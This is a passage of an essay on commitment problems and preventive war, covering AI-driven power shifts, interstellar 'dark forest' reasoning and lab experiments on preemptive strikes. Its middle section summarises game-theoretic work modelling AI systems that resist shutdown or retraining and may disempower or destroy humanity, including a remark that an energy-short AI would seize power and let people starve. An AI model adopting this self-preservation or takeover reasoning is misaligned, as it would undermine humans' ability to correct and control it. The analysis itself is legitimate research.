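War is costly, so under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) found essentially two reasons why rational states might fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a good settlement exists but one side would later gain by breaking it. Better information can solve only the first problem.

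### A promise that expires

Suppose A and B share a territory that yields 1 unit a year for five years. Either can start a war in any year. War destroys a fifth of the yield from then on, and the winner takes the rest. B would win a war this year with probability 0.8, but A is growing stronger, and from next year B's chance of winning will be 0.3.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.2. If it waits, it can get at most the whole yield of 1 this year. From next year, A could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year from a war, so it will never leave B more than 0.44 a year. B can therefore get at most 1 + 4 × 0.44 = 2.76 from peace, which is less than 3.2, so it attacks now.

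The war leaves A with 0.8. Both would do better if A gave B the whole yield this year and 0.6 in each later year, because B would then get 3.4 and A 1.6. A would gladly promise this, but next year keeping the promise would leave it with 0.4 a year when it could expect 0.56 from fighting. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states want such a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. B has judged A correctly, so reading A's private papers would only confirm its fears.

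A smaller shift in power would not cause a war. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, B could expect 0.56 a year from fighting later, so A would have to offer at least that much. If B also received the whole of this year's yield, it would get at least 3.24 in total, so it would wait.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism links preventive war to pre-emptive attack. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that when striking first brings an advantage, a side that holds back lets that advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and sudden shift in power. A's promise to B would have to outlast any crisis, though, because A would gain by breaking it in each of the four later years. Leventoğlu and Slantchev also point out that the theory explains why such wars begin, but not how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side is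 destroyed.

### Benign aims and temporary restraint

Two governments can both be benign, meaning that they prefer peace to a one-sided attack, for very different reasons. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each. One would gain 0.7 from victory and lose 0.2 in lives and money. The other would gain 2 and lose 1.5. Both value an attack at 0.5, less than peace, so both are benign and will keep the same truces and make the same costly gestures.

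If new weapons allow victory without losses, the first government values an attack at 0.7 and still prefers peace, but the second values it at 2 and becomes hostile. The second government's aims haven't changed, but it had preferred peace because of the losses it expected from war. A rival could predict these responses only if it knew why each government preferred peace. Past conduct is poor evidence of that, because neither government has ever been able to win without losses.

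### A state that expects to dominate

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply these problems to artificial intelligence. They imagine that the United States is about to develop AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, well before any other country. Some writers think this would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. A rival might risk even nuclear war to prevent this if it thought the United States would use the advantage to threaten its survival.

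Patell and Guest are not certain that such an advantage is possible, since the country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. But a rival could start a preventive war even if the advantage would never have materialised. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would leave them alone even if it could easily defeat them.

Two problems make assuring others of peaceful intent harder here than in ordinary cases. The *power shift problem* is that evidence and penalties that matter today may not matter later. A sum of money that seems enormous now could be trivial after AI has transformed the economy, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States for anything. The *type shift problem* is that intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive government, or the same leaders may become more aggressive as they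 get closer to dominance.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

They study the problem with a simple game. State A is about to gain the advantage, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A first sends a signal that reduces its own payoff by m. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If B waits, A gains the advantage and can use it against B. Using it is worth V<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. B then loses V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than c. If A leaves B alone, both get 0, before subtracting m from A's payoff. The table gives the results when c is 1, V<sub>D</sub> is 5 and V<sub>B</sub> is 10.

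| Kind of cost | When A pays | Example | Can it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it uses the advantage | Public anger at a broken promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least 5 |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI systems follow published rules | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | No |
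| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost if it leaves B alone | Assets deposited with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least 5 |

Sunk costs fail because an aggressive A has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. A restrained A would pay at most 1 to avoid a war that would cost it 1. An aggressive A would pay up to 6, because it would avoid the same war and later gain 5 from dominating B. It would therefore match any payment a restrained A would make. Instalments fail for the same reason. The problem is worse here than with burning money in the running game, where benign and hostile players would pay the same amount.

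Tying hands and deposits both penalize A for an unprovoked attack. A penalty of 5 cancels A's gain from dominance, so even an aggressive A leaves B alone, and B doesn't need to know which type of A it faces.

These costs can reveal A's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive A would rather fight a preventive war now than leave its advantage unused. A might prefer war if it expected B to develop powerful AI too and become a danger. With the numbers above, A would have to expect to lose at least 1 from this danger, and the penalty would have to be at least 6.

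Patell and Guest doubt that public anger alone could be a large enough penalty, especially if the country gained from breaking its promise. Deposits don't depend on public anger, but they would have to be worth as much as world dominance.

They suppose that a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability p before it gains the advantage. B then waits only if p is at most c/V<sub>B</sub>, or 10% in this example. A tied-hands promise still works after such a change if the penalty is already large enough, although they present the change as a way for the promise to fail. A newly aggressive government facing a penalty of 5 would leave B alone, just as one that had always been aggressive would. The change matters if the penalty is smaller than 5, or if the new leaders value dominance at more than 5.

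Patell and Guest propose building up the penalty through many small measures. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, write that principle into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Depending on its wording, such a law might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could be over within a week and involve no troops. A war powers bill introduced in 2014, for example, covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Diplomacy mostly consists of statements that an insincere government could make just as easily, but Patell and Guest think regular meetings could help with the type shift problem by giving rivals fresh evidence of what the current leaders want.

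### Removing the option to attack

A state could also try to make the attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. For example, it might build only AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to design them for anyone. If rivals were sure of this, they would have nothing to fear from changes in the state's goals.

They would find it very hard to be sure. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would have to check every system it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same restriction. Inspectors would have to check for all of this in a country that wanted to protect its technical secrets.

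Patell and Guest also describe "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The owner might fool the sensors with a fake attack to unlock its weapons, while a rival might hide a real attack from the sensors to keep the weapons locked. A missile that disables itself over foreign territory would be easier to trust, because it only has to detect its own location.

A state could also arrange its own punishment in advance. It could install a mechanism that cuts the power to its military data centres if it launches a first strike. Or it could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its word. The chips would act as a deposit that the state could leave in place indefinitely. An aggressive state might try to recapture them, but it would have to attack the host and its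 rival at the same time.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today, and they aren't sure it should. But the constraints might need to last only a few years if rivals expected to catch up.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest conclude that making a credible promise would be difficult if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them. It might still be possible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. Patell and Guest think the task is much more manageable in practice, because rivals will probably doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that it would use it to destroy them.

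Suppose B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is aggressive. In the example above, B waits only if the chance that A will dominate it is at most 10%. If B is sure that A will gain the advantage, an assurance has to reduce the 80% to 10%. But if B thinks there is only a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that A would be the one to gain it, the chance that A will dominate B starts at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20%. An assurance then only has to reduce the 80% to 40%.

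The assurance might also remove some of the doubt that made it easier, because a government that announces strict rules for AI weapons may convince its rival that such weapons are coming. If B raised the first two probabilities to 70% and 90%, the danger would be 25% even after its estimate of A's aggressiveness had fallen to 40%, so the assurance would make war more likely. Patell and Guest recognise this risk in some of their proposals, including changes to the secrecy rules for advanced weapons. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, because such changes are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near.

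### Humans and AI systems as the two sides

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a conflict between humans and AI systems that can make long-term plans, have roughly human abilities and pursue goals that people don't share. They treat each side as a single player. Humans attack by shutting the systems down, retraining them or taking total control of them, while the AI systems attack by permanently disempowering or destroying humanity.

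| | AI systems hold back | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between two hostile players. If they described their goals honestly, they would only confirm that they had reason to fear each other.

Salib and Goldstein trace these payoffs to current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company has reason to replace a system that spends expensive computing time on its own goals, and the system has reason to resist because it can't achieve those goals if the company deletes or retrains it. Police and governments would side with the company, so the system's potential enemies include humanity in general. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game might be a stag hunt or chicken instead, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma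 partly because it is the hardest to solve. If AI systems mainly wanted to avoid deletion and had little use for human resources, the stag hunt would be a better model and mutual assurance could be more effective.

In their game, a contract not to attack would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. They also consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. Suppose humans still exploit the systems, but the law makes them do so more gently, which moves 1,500 in payoff from humans to the systems. The systems then get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so they obey. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone.

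This peace is fragile. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because giving the AI systems the 1,000 they could get by fighting would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the right later, and the systems would expect them to. If humans thought the systems were becoming stronger, they would have a preventive motive to withdraw it soon.

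### Trade instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI system might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it could use as it liked. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides would gain from it. If each exchange is worth 3 to each party, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a side would get by attacking while the other did not. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which peaceful trade and mutual attack are both equilibria.

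They recommend granting these rights early, before AI systems are capable of a serious attack. Humans could still take everything the systems produced at that stage, so sharing it would be a costly signal that humans intended to cooperate.

The calculation depends on trade lasting a very long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the usual practice of giving less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of being the last, all future trade would be worth at most 3,000 on average, however many exchanges were possible. For it to reach 5,000, the chance would have to be below 0.06%. The payoffs are illustrative, and more valuable exchanges would relax this limit, but a party that expects trade to end soon has much less reason to keep the peace.

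Trade would end if people had nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI systems might hire people even if the systems were better at every task. A system whose goal was to discover prime numbers, for example, might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could spend all its computing time on mathematics. This works if the system is short of computer chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

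Critics may also worry that AI systems would use their earnings to become powerful enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein respond that, in their model, war is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. They concede that the delay could be disastrous, since humans might have won the earlier war. They therefore propose making the rights conditional on duties. AI systems could lose money or permission to trade if they bought weapons or improved their own abilities without human oversight. These penalties would deter AI systems because they would have property to lose. Humans could also invest in defences, or in a way to cripple the production of advanced chips if they were about to lose.

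All of these measures have to keep pace with the growth of AI power. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that either side is equally likely to win and that destroys 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both could do better by settling. If AI systems later became strong enough to win 99% of the time while destroying only 1% of resources, they could expect about 98% from war. They would then leave humans more than 2% only if trade with humans made up the difference. Humans who foresaw this might prefer to fight for 40% now. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer, but it does so only if the value of future trade grows at least as fast as the AI systems' ability to win with little destruction.

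There is evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But we can infer little from this about a party that could win a war with almost no losses and replace its trading partners' labour.

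An earlier paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025), treats the same conflict as a bargaining problem and argues that both of Fearon's causes of war are especially likely to apply. Humans find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. AI abilities may also increase in sudden jumps, which are more dangerous than gradual growth because a large enough shift, as in the five-year example, leaves the declining side with no peaceful offer it can trust.

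In that paper, Salib and Goldstein also consider letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. They are undecided about political rights, noting that foreign companies can usually rely on their contracts without a vote. They are more confident that AI systems should not have broad privacy rights, which would make it harder for humans to see a shift in power coming.

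## Can strangers who barely communicate reassure each other?

Governments that distrust each other can still talk, exchange inspectors and watch each other's troops. Two civilizations that detected each other across interstellar distances are a useful case to study because they could do almost none of this. If they were 50 light years apart, the reply to a question would take a century to arrive, and they would have no common language, history or court. All the work on this case is theoretical, because nobody has ever observed such a meeting.

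### The Dark Forest argument

The best-known version comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. Its characters argue from two axioms and two further claims:

1. Survival is a civilization's first need.
2. Civilizations keep expanding, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. Two civilizations that find each other face a *chain of suspicion*. Even if both are benign, neither can confirm that the other believes it to be benign.
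4. A *technological explosion* can make a weak civilization dangerous in less time than a message takes to arrive.

The conclusion is that a civilization should hide and destroy any other it finds. The universe is like a dark forest full of armed hunters who keep quiet and shoot whatever they meet. This would also explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations.

The third claim is the problem of one-sided trust, and the fourth adds a preventive motive, since a harmless neighbour may later become dangerous. *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) combines the two. In its model, a strong civilization that is unsure what a weaker one wants may attack if it expects to be overtaken. But the model assumes that attacks always destroy a weaker target and arrive instantly, so it omits the delays that make the interstellar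 case unusual.

### How far does suspicion spread?

*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) shows that the two axioms, that civilizations put survival first and that they compete for finite resources, do not by themselves rule out peace. Civilizations could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if somebody punished attackers, if strikes nearly always failed, or if they could respond to each other quickly enough.

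Two hostile players can sometimes keep the peace by threatening to answer one attack with endless attacks, but only if retaliation would come soon enough. With the payoffs of the running game, and if each side values every year 1% less than the year before, Ou's formula implies that a round trip must take less than about 69 years, so the two could be up to about 35 light years apart. If they discounted the future by only 0.1% a year, the limit would be almost 350 light years. The threat doesn't deter an attack, though, if the first strike would leave nobody to retaliate.

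Ou then supposes that two civilizations have located each other, and that any strike destroys its target with probability s. A strike that fails reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back. A civilization that waits dies only if the other side strikes and succeeds. One that strikes first dies only if its own strike fails and the reply succeeds, which has probability (1 − s) × s. Striking first is therefore safer only if the chance that the other side will strike is above 1 − s. (Ou also counts the cost of striking, which is tiny compared with extinction.)

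If s is 0.7, a civilization should strike only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance of being attacked. However bad extinction would be, this threshold is no lower, because a failed strike risks extinction too.

Suppose 10% of civilizations strike whatever they find. If all the others have the same 30% threshold, none of them strikes and the chain of suspicion stops at 10%, as in Schelling's game. If their thresholds are instead spread evenly between zero and 100%, the expected chance of attack rises to 100%, much as in Baliga and Sjöström's game with private costs. But the novel's premises don't imply such a spread. An earlier version of Ou's article assumed it, and Ou corrected this in September 2026.

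With 10% of civilizations hostile, mutual restraint is an equilibrium as long as s is at most about 0.9, but that doesn't make peace secure. Once s is above 0.45, attacking is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice at even odds of being attacked. When s is between 0.45 and about 0.9, two benign civilizations could live in peace, but each would need some reason to expect restraint from the other.

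### Messages without a shared language

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) doubt that radio messages could provide that reason. They draw on a view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them in a context. A traveller can learn a language from scratch by living among its speakers and seeing what they do as they talk, but two civilizations exchanging signals could not watch each other this way. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that the lack of communication may lead both into a Hobbesian trap, in which fear drives them to the risk-dominant choice and they may destroy each other. They therefore think it would be very dangerous to spread knowledge of another civilization's location.

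They take their payoffs from a two-player game about the United States and the Soviet Union, in which war is risk-dominant. Whether that also holds between civilizations depends on how often strikes succeed, which nobody knows. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) reports that they acknowledge the conclusion that humanity ought to strike first "might be premature".

Translation might not help much, since even a party planning to attack could make a perfectly clear promise of peace. A would have some evidence of B's peaceful intent, without any shared language, if it could tell that B had located it long ago and had not attacked.

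A message also reveals where its sender is. In Ou's model, with 10% of civilizations hostile and s at 0.7, a civilization faces at least a 7% chance of destruction once another finds it. A broadcast that made discovery one percentage point more likely would therefore add at least 0.07 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A civilization that puts survival above all else would almost never accept this added risk in exchange for the benefits of contact. Ou therefore finds the case for silence much stronger than the case for striking. In a simulation of 100 civilizations that copied the strategies of survivors, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5% in every run. Striking died out too, mainly because most of the civilizations that others found had not found their attackers and so were no threat to them.

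In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) thinks sending messages is fairly safe. A suspicious listener has to consider that a message may be bait from a civilization that wants to draw out attackers and destroy them, so even a message that nobody understands or believes could discourage an attack. Korhonen is more worried about probes. A 1,000-kilogram object travelling at half the speed of light would carry as much energy as half the world's nuclear weapons, so the target could easily mistake a peaceful probe for an attack.

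### Reassurance without a message

Two civilizations might also come to expect peace without communicating. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding a civilization nearby would be evidence that many others exist unseen, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if civilizations were extremely rare. Since none of them has destroyed humanity, some mechanism may prevent such attacks. If both sides assumed that the other was unlikely to attack, they would avoid the trap. Neither would have to be certain, but each would also need to think that the other had reached the same conclusion.

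The argument depends on why civilizations leave each other alone, which Jebari and Asker do not specify. If civilizations do so only because they rarely find each other, the protection ends as soon as two of them do. Survival is also weak evidence of safety, because even in a very dangerous galaxy, any civilization able to consider the question would have survived so far.

### When others may be watching

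The presence of many unseen civilizations can also make an attack more likely. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analyse several situations from Liu's novels as games. One is a volunteer's dilemma, in which many civilizations know a planet's position and each wants it destroyed but would prefer that another carry out the strike.

Suppose a civilization that strikes loses a fifth as much as it gains from the planet's destruction. In the equilibrium where all potential attackers behave alike, the chance that at least one strikes is 96% if there are two of them. If there are a hundred, each has less than a 2% chance of striking, but the chance that at least one does is still 80%. Even assurances from most neighbours would do little to protect the planet.

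The same danger can protect a weak civilization from a strong one. In another of Navarro and Pereau's games, Earth and its enemy Trisolaris would both be destroyed if their positions were revealed, so Earth can deter an attack by threatening to broadcast them.

Korhonen argues that any attacker should worry about witnesses. To escape punishment, it would have to identify all its targets, hit them, destroy them, and avoid retaliation by any other civilization, including ones it had never detected. An attacker that was 95% sure of succeeding at each of these four steps would still face a 19% risk of punishment. Its weapons would also take decades or centuries to arrive, and the victim could grow much stronger in that time.

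Korhonen adds that a civilization too strong to fear retaliation would have little reason to attack, since the victim could never threaten it. But a victim that is weak now may become dangerous later. Ou ran a second simulation in which civilizations grow and reason about the danger. Those that were not hostile struck 68% of the civilizations they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1% of their equals. Over all discoveries, they struck 36% of the time. That rate barely changed when every hostile civilization was removed, but it fell to 14% when each strike had a 60% chance of revealing the attacker to everyone else. These numbers depend on settings that Ou chose, including that attackers lose very little by striking.

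### When nobody can count the players

An attacker that worries about witnesses has to guess about parties it has never seen. Dam works out how much this matters. Ten of the sixteen treatments of first strikes that Dam examined assume that everybody knows who all the players are. Dam assumes that nobody can be certain of this, because undetected parties may exist. Dam notes that autonomous agents on open computer networks face the same uncertainty.

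In Dam's model, A has located B and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. A wants to survive as long as possible. Striking is easiest to justify when B is a known aggressor. In this case, A is certain that B will attack in every step after the first. B's attacks succeed 99% of the time and A's succeed 90% of the time. Even when nobody attacks it, A has only a 90% chance of surviving each step.

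Of the first step and two later ones, A expects to be alive at the start of 1.91 if it does nothing and 2.63 if it strikes. So striking gains A 0.722 steps if nobody else acts.

But an unseen party might destroy B anyway, then help A if A had held back and attack A if A had struck. A could then expect almost 2.8 steps from holding back and about 1.9 from striking, so striking would lose it 0.9. If A puts the chance that an unseen party acts at w, striking is better even in this worst case only if

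(1 − w) × 0.722 ≥ w × 0.9,

which means that w must be at most about 0.445. Above that threshold, at least some beliefs about what the unseen party would do make holding back the better choice, although A knows for certain that B will attack.

If two hundred steps follow, the threshold falls to 0.039. A strike then gains A only about seven steps, because A will probably die before long from the ordinary 10% risk. A stranger that removed this risk could give it almost 180 more. Dam proves that the threshold is below one half for every course of action, whatever A knows about B.

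The threshold falls steeply only because strangers might help A. If A could assume that none would, the threshold would barely change, from 0.471 over two later steps to 0.474 over two hundred. The threshold also depends on how far away the strangers are. Over six later steps, it rises from the original 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen party can respond before the fifth later step, but A can never be sure that nobody is closer.

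The case for collaboration is much stronger if A knows that B will return it and this removes A's ordinary 10% risk in each later step. Over sixty later steps, A can then expect to be alive for 55 instead of 10. The threshold is 0.459, or 0.85 if A can rule out help from strangers. A stranger that punished A for collaborating could take away only the few steps A would have had on its own, which is little compared with the gain. But A must be certain about B, and two civilizations that can barely communicate are unlikely to have that certainty.

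The theorem doesn't show that A should hold back, and neither does any other argument for doing nothing that ignores unseen parties. The theorem also doesn't estimate how likely such parties are to act or explain why they would help. Someone with definite beliefs about these parties might have good reason to strike even if the parties were very likely to act. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that knows every course of action but one would destroy it.

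Unseen parties can even make striking safer. In one of Dam's examples, B is no threat, but a strong attacker that A hasn't seen is about to strike A. If A strikes B, it reveals itself to a second, weaker attacker, which attacks A first and usually fails. The strong attacker expects that A may already be gone and uses its only attack elsewhere. A is then alive for an expected 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had left B alone.

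Dam's result also concerns a single agent's choice. If A holds back because it fears witnesses, B is safer, but B will not feel safer unless it knows that A reasons this way.

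## Do people in experiments strike first, and does reassurance stop them?

Psychologists and economists have paid people to play games in which the only gain from attacking is safety, so anyone who attacks does so out of fear or a wish to hurt the other player. These experiments let researchers observe what frightened players do, which theorists have to assume.

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced the simplest of these games. As *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes it, two people sit at separate computers with 1,500 yen each, and for 60 seconds either can press a button. If neither does, both keep all their money. Otherwise, the first to press pays 100 yen, while the other loses 1,000 yen and can't strike back. Both do best if neither presses, so the game is a stag hunt for people who care only about their own money.

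Almost half of the participants pressed the button. In another version, only one player had a button and so had nothing to fear. Only one of the 26 players in that position pressed it. A player who wanted to leave the other worse off could have done so just as easily in this version, so fear seems to explain nearly all of the attacks.

If both players press, each is about equally likely to be first, so each gets 950 yen on average. Pressing therefore pays more than waiting if the chance that the other player will press is above 18%. Almost half of the participants pressed, so pressing was the more profitable choice and fear of the other player was justified, as it is on Myerson's aggressive island.

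Later experiments used different stakes. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* reports a repeat with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan, who stood to lose less. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, ran the game with 399 students, some playing alone and some in groups of three. Chipman (2017), in *The Value of Hope*, describes experiments by Nir Halevy, a professor of organizational behavior at Stanford, who paid in dollars. The table gives the results for individuals playing against other individuals under ordinary conditions. The break-even column shows how likely an attack must be for striking to pay better than waiting.

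| Experiment | Neither strikes | Strikes first | Is struck first | Break-even chance | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 1,400 yen | 500 yen | 18% | Almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 yen | 900 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues | 500 yen | 400 yen | 100 yen | 40% | About 40% |
| Halevy, as told by Chipman | $3 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 50% |

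Striking clearly lost players money only in the second experiment. Its lower strike rate fits the theory, since a player with less to lose from a surprise attack can tolerate more risk. But Mifune and colleagues' participants could tolerate slightly more risk still, and about twice as many of them struck. They had first done a rehearsal in which everyone experienced being struck, and then had five minutes to think it over. That may have made the danger more vivid, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

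### Whom people fear

People don't seem to fear strangers just because they belong to another group. The Hokkaido researchers grouped participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the strike rate was 19.3% both against opponents from the same group and against those from the other. Simunovic and colleagues had earlier found rates of 29% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

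Real nationalities made more difference. *War or Peace?* (2017) reports a version of the game with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students, each of whom faced an opponent from each country. Chinese students struck Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than they struck other Chinese, and struck American opponents 12 points more often. Japanese students struck Chinese opponents 25 points more often than they struck other Japanese, and struck American opponents 11 points more often. The American students treated all three nationalities alike.

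The students also estimated how many of their opponents would strike. Their average estimates ranged from 34%, for Chinese students facing each other, to 62%, for Japanese students facing Chinese ones. With these payoffs, striking was more profitable once the chance of attack passed roughly 18% to 25%, depending on the country. A student with average expectations who cared only about money would therefore have struck every time. Many students didn't, and they often struck less than they expected their opponents to. The researchers suggest that fairness or morality held them back.

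Groups of three that faced a lone individual struck about twice as often as anybody else. Individuals struck groups about as often as they struck each other, and groups struck other groups at a similar rate. Mifune and colleagues had not predicted this. They expected people to strike groups more often because they would fear a group more than an individual.

Mifune and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that a lone opponent could do three times as much damage to a group as the group could do in return, because a strike against a group took 400 yen from each member, or 1,200 yen in all. The other is that the groups may have expected a person facing three opponents to panic and strike first. If so, they were wrong, because individuals in that position were no quicker to attack than usual. A strong side that makes this mistake needs to hear that the weaker side isn't afraid, which is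 different from an assurance of good intentions.

### What happens when the threat goes away

If fear causes the attacks, removing the threat should stop them. In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016) tested this with groups. Participants pre-emptively attacked other groups that posed a potential threat, and removing the threat "led to full peace".

*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* reports that 39 of 69 people (57%) struck when both players could strike. When the opponent had no way to strike, 23 of 71 people (32%) still did, compared with one in 26 in the study by Simunovic and colleagues, a difference too large to put down to chance. Many of these participants were therefore willing to pay to hurt an opponent who posed no threat, although fear still raised the strike rate by 24 percentage points.

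The same participants also played a game with a second, blue button. In this kind of game, pressing the blue button costs both players the same small amount and protects the one who presses it. When they had this option, 13% of those who faced a threat pressed the red button, compared with 17% of those who faced no threat. So perhaps one person in seven wanted to do harm, with or without a threat. That share is below every break-even chance in the table, which suggests that people in such games are in more danger from players who attack out of fear than from players who attack out of malice. The estimate is rough, because 11% of those who faced no threat paid to press the blue button, which gained them nothing, and some of them may have misunderstood the game.

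In *War or Peace?*, students who had pressed the red button could switch to a blue one afterwards. Switching didn't change their own earnings if they had struck first, but it spared the other person a heavy loss. More than half of the strikers in each country switched, whatever the opponent's nationality. In the two most hostile pairings, only 15% of all the Chinese students stayed with the red button against Japanese opponents, and 24% of all the Japanese students did so against Chinese opponents. Most strikers stopped doing harm once they had another way to be safe, which seems to support Jervis's point about defensive weapons.

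### Arms races in the laboratory

In a one-shot game, a player risks attack only once. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) designed a first-strike game in which two players earn money over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses all past earnings and most future ones, and can no longer strike. The attacker gains only protection from a later attack.

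Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness among their participants, but a strong fear of it. *Arms Races and Conflict*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), reports that up to 80% struck. The rate may be so high partly because small risks add up over repeated rounds. For example, a 5% chance of attack in each round gives a 46% chance of at least one attack over twelve rounds. Abbink and de Haan also found that mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably.

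Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons to the game and ran it with 228 students at Monash University in Australia. In each of twelve rounds, a player won between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars in a lottery and could buy a "rocket" for a dollar. A strike cost $1.50 and deactivated whichever player had fewer rockets, or both if they had the same number. A thirteenth round allowed only strikes. Nobody could make money from rockets or strikes, so players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have bought a rocket or launched a strike.

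| Version of the game | Pairs in which somebody struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Both start equal and see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Both start equal and can't see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and both can see | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
| The same, with a chance to trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

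When the players could see each other's rockets, one side gained a lead in 17 pairs, and a strike followed in 13 of them, immediately in nine cases. When the rockets were hidden, one side gained a lead in 16 pairs, and nobody in those pairs struck. The only three strikes with hidden rockets came in pairs with equal numbers of rockets, and each destroyed both players. One of the three attackers later said it had been a mistake.

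This is good evidence for deterrence by doubt, at least when a failed attack destroys the attacker. A player who couldn't see the other's arsenal had to allow that it might be larger. Inspectors who revealed the true numbers would have shown some players that they could attack safely. Secrecy didn't save money, though, and players spent about as much on rockets as before.

Staying equally armed kept the peace, but it was expensive. In 12 of the 29 pairs that could see each other's rockets, both players bought a rocket in every round. None of these players struck, but each spent $12 on rockets they never used. Participants in the experiment took home $31.50 on average.

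In the version with a head start, 15 of the 21 strikes came when one player led by only half a rocket. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, which left the leader safe even if the other player bought another one. A secure lead may make the stronger side less likely to strike, which would fit Chassang and Padro i Miquel's result about unequal strength. But nine players struck in the first round, before the gap could widen, so the figures may only reflect that the most aggressive players didn't wait.

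In the trading version, the two players could also divide $7 in each round if they agreed on the shares within a minute. Nearly nine in ten final demands in peaceful pairs were for exactly half, $3.50, which was more than the lottery's top prize. A strike permanently ended the trade, and strikes fell from 70% of pairs to 27%.

Trade made peace more valuable, which raises the mistrust cutoff. It also let each player see the other behave fairly round after round, which may itself have reassured them. The experiment can't separate these effects. A version in which a computer paid both players the extra money as long as neither struck would show how much of the peace came from the players' dealings with each other.

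### Do costly gestures work on real people?

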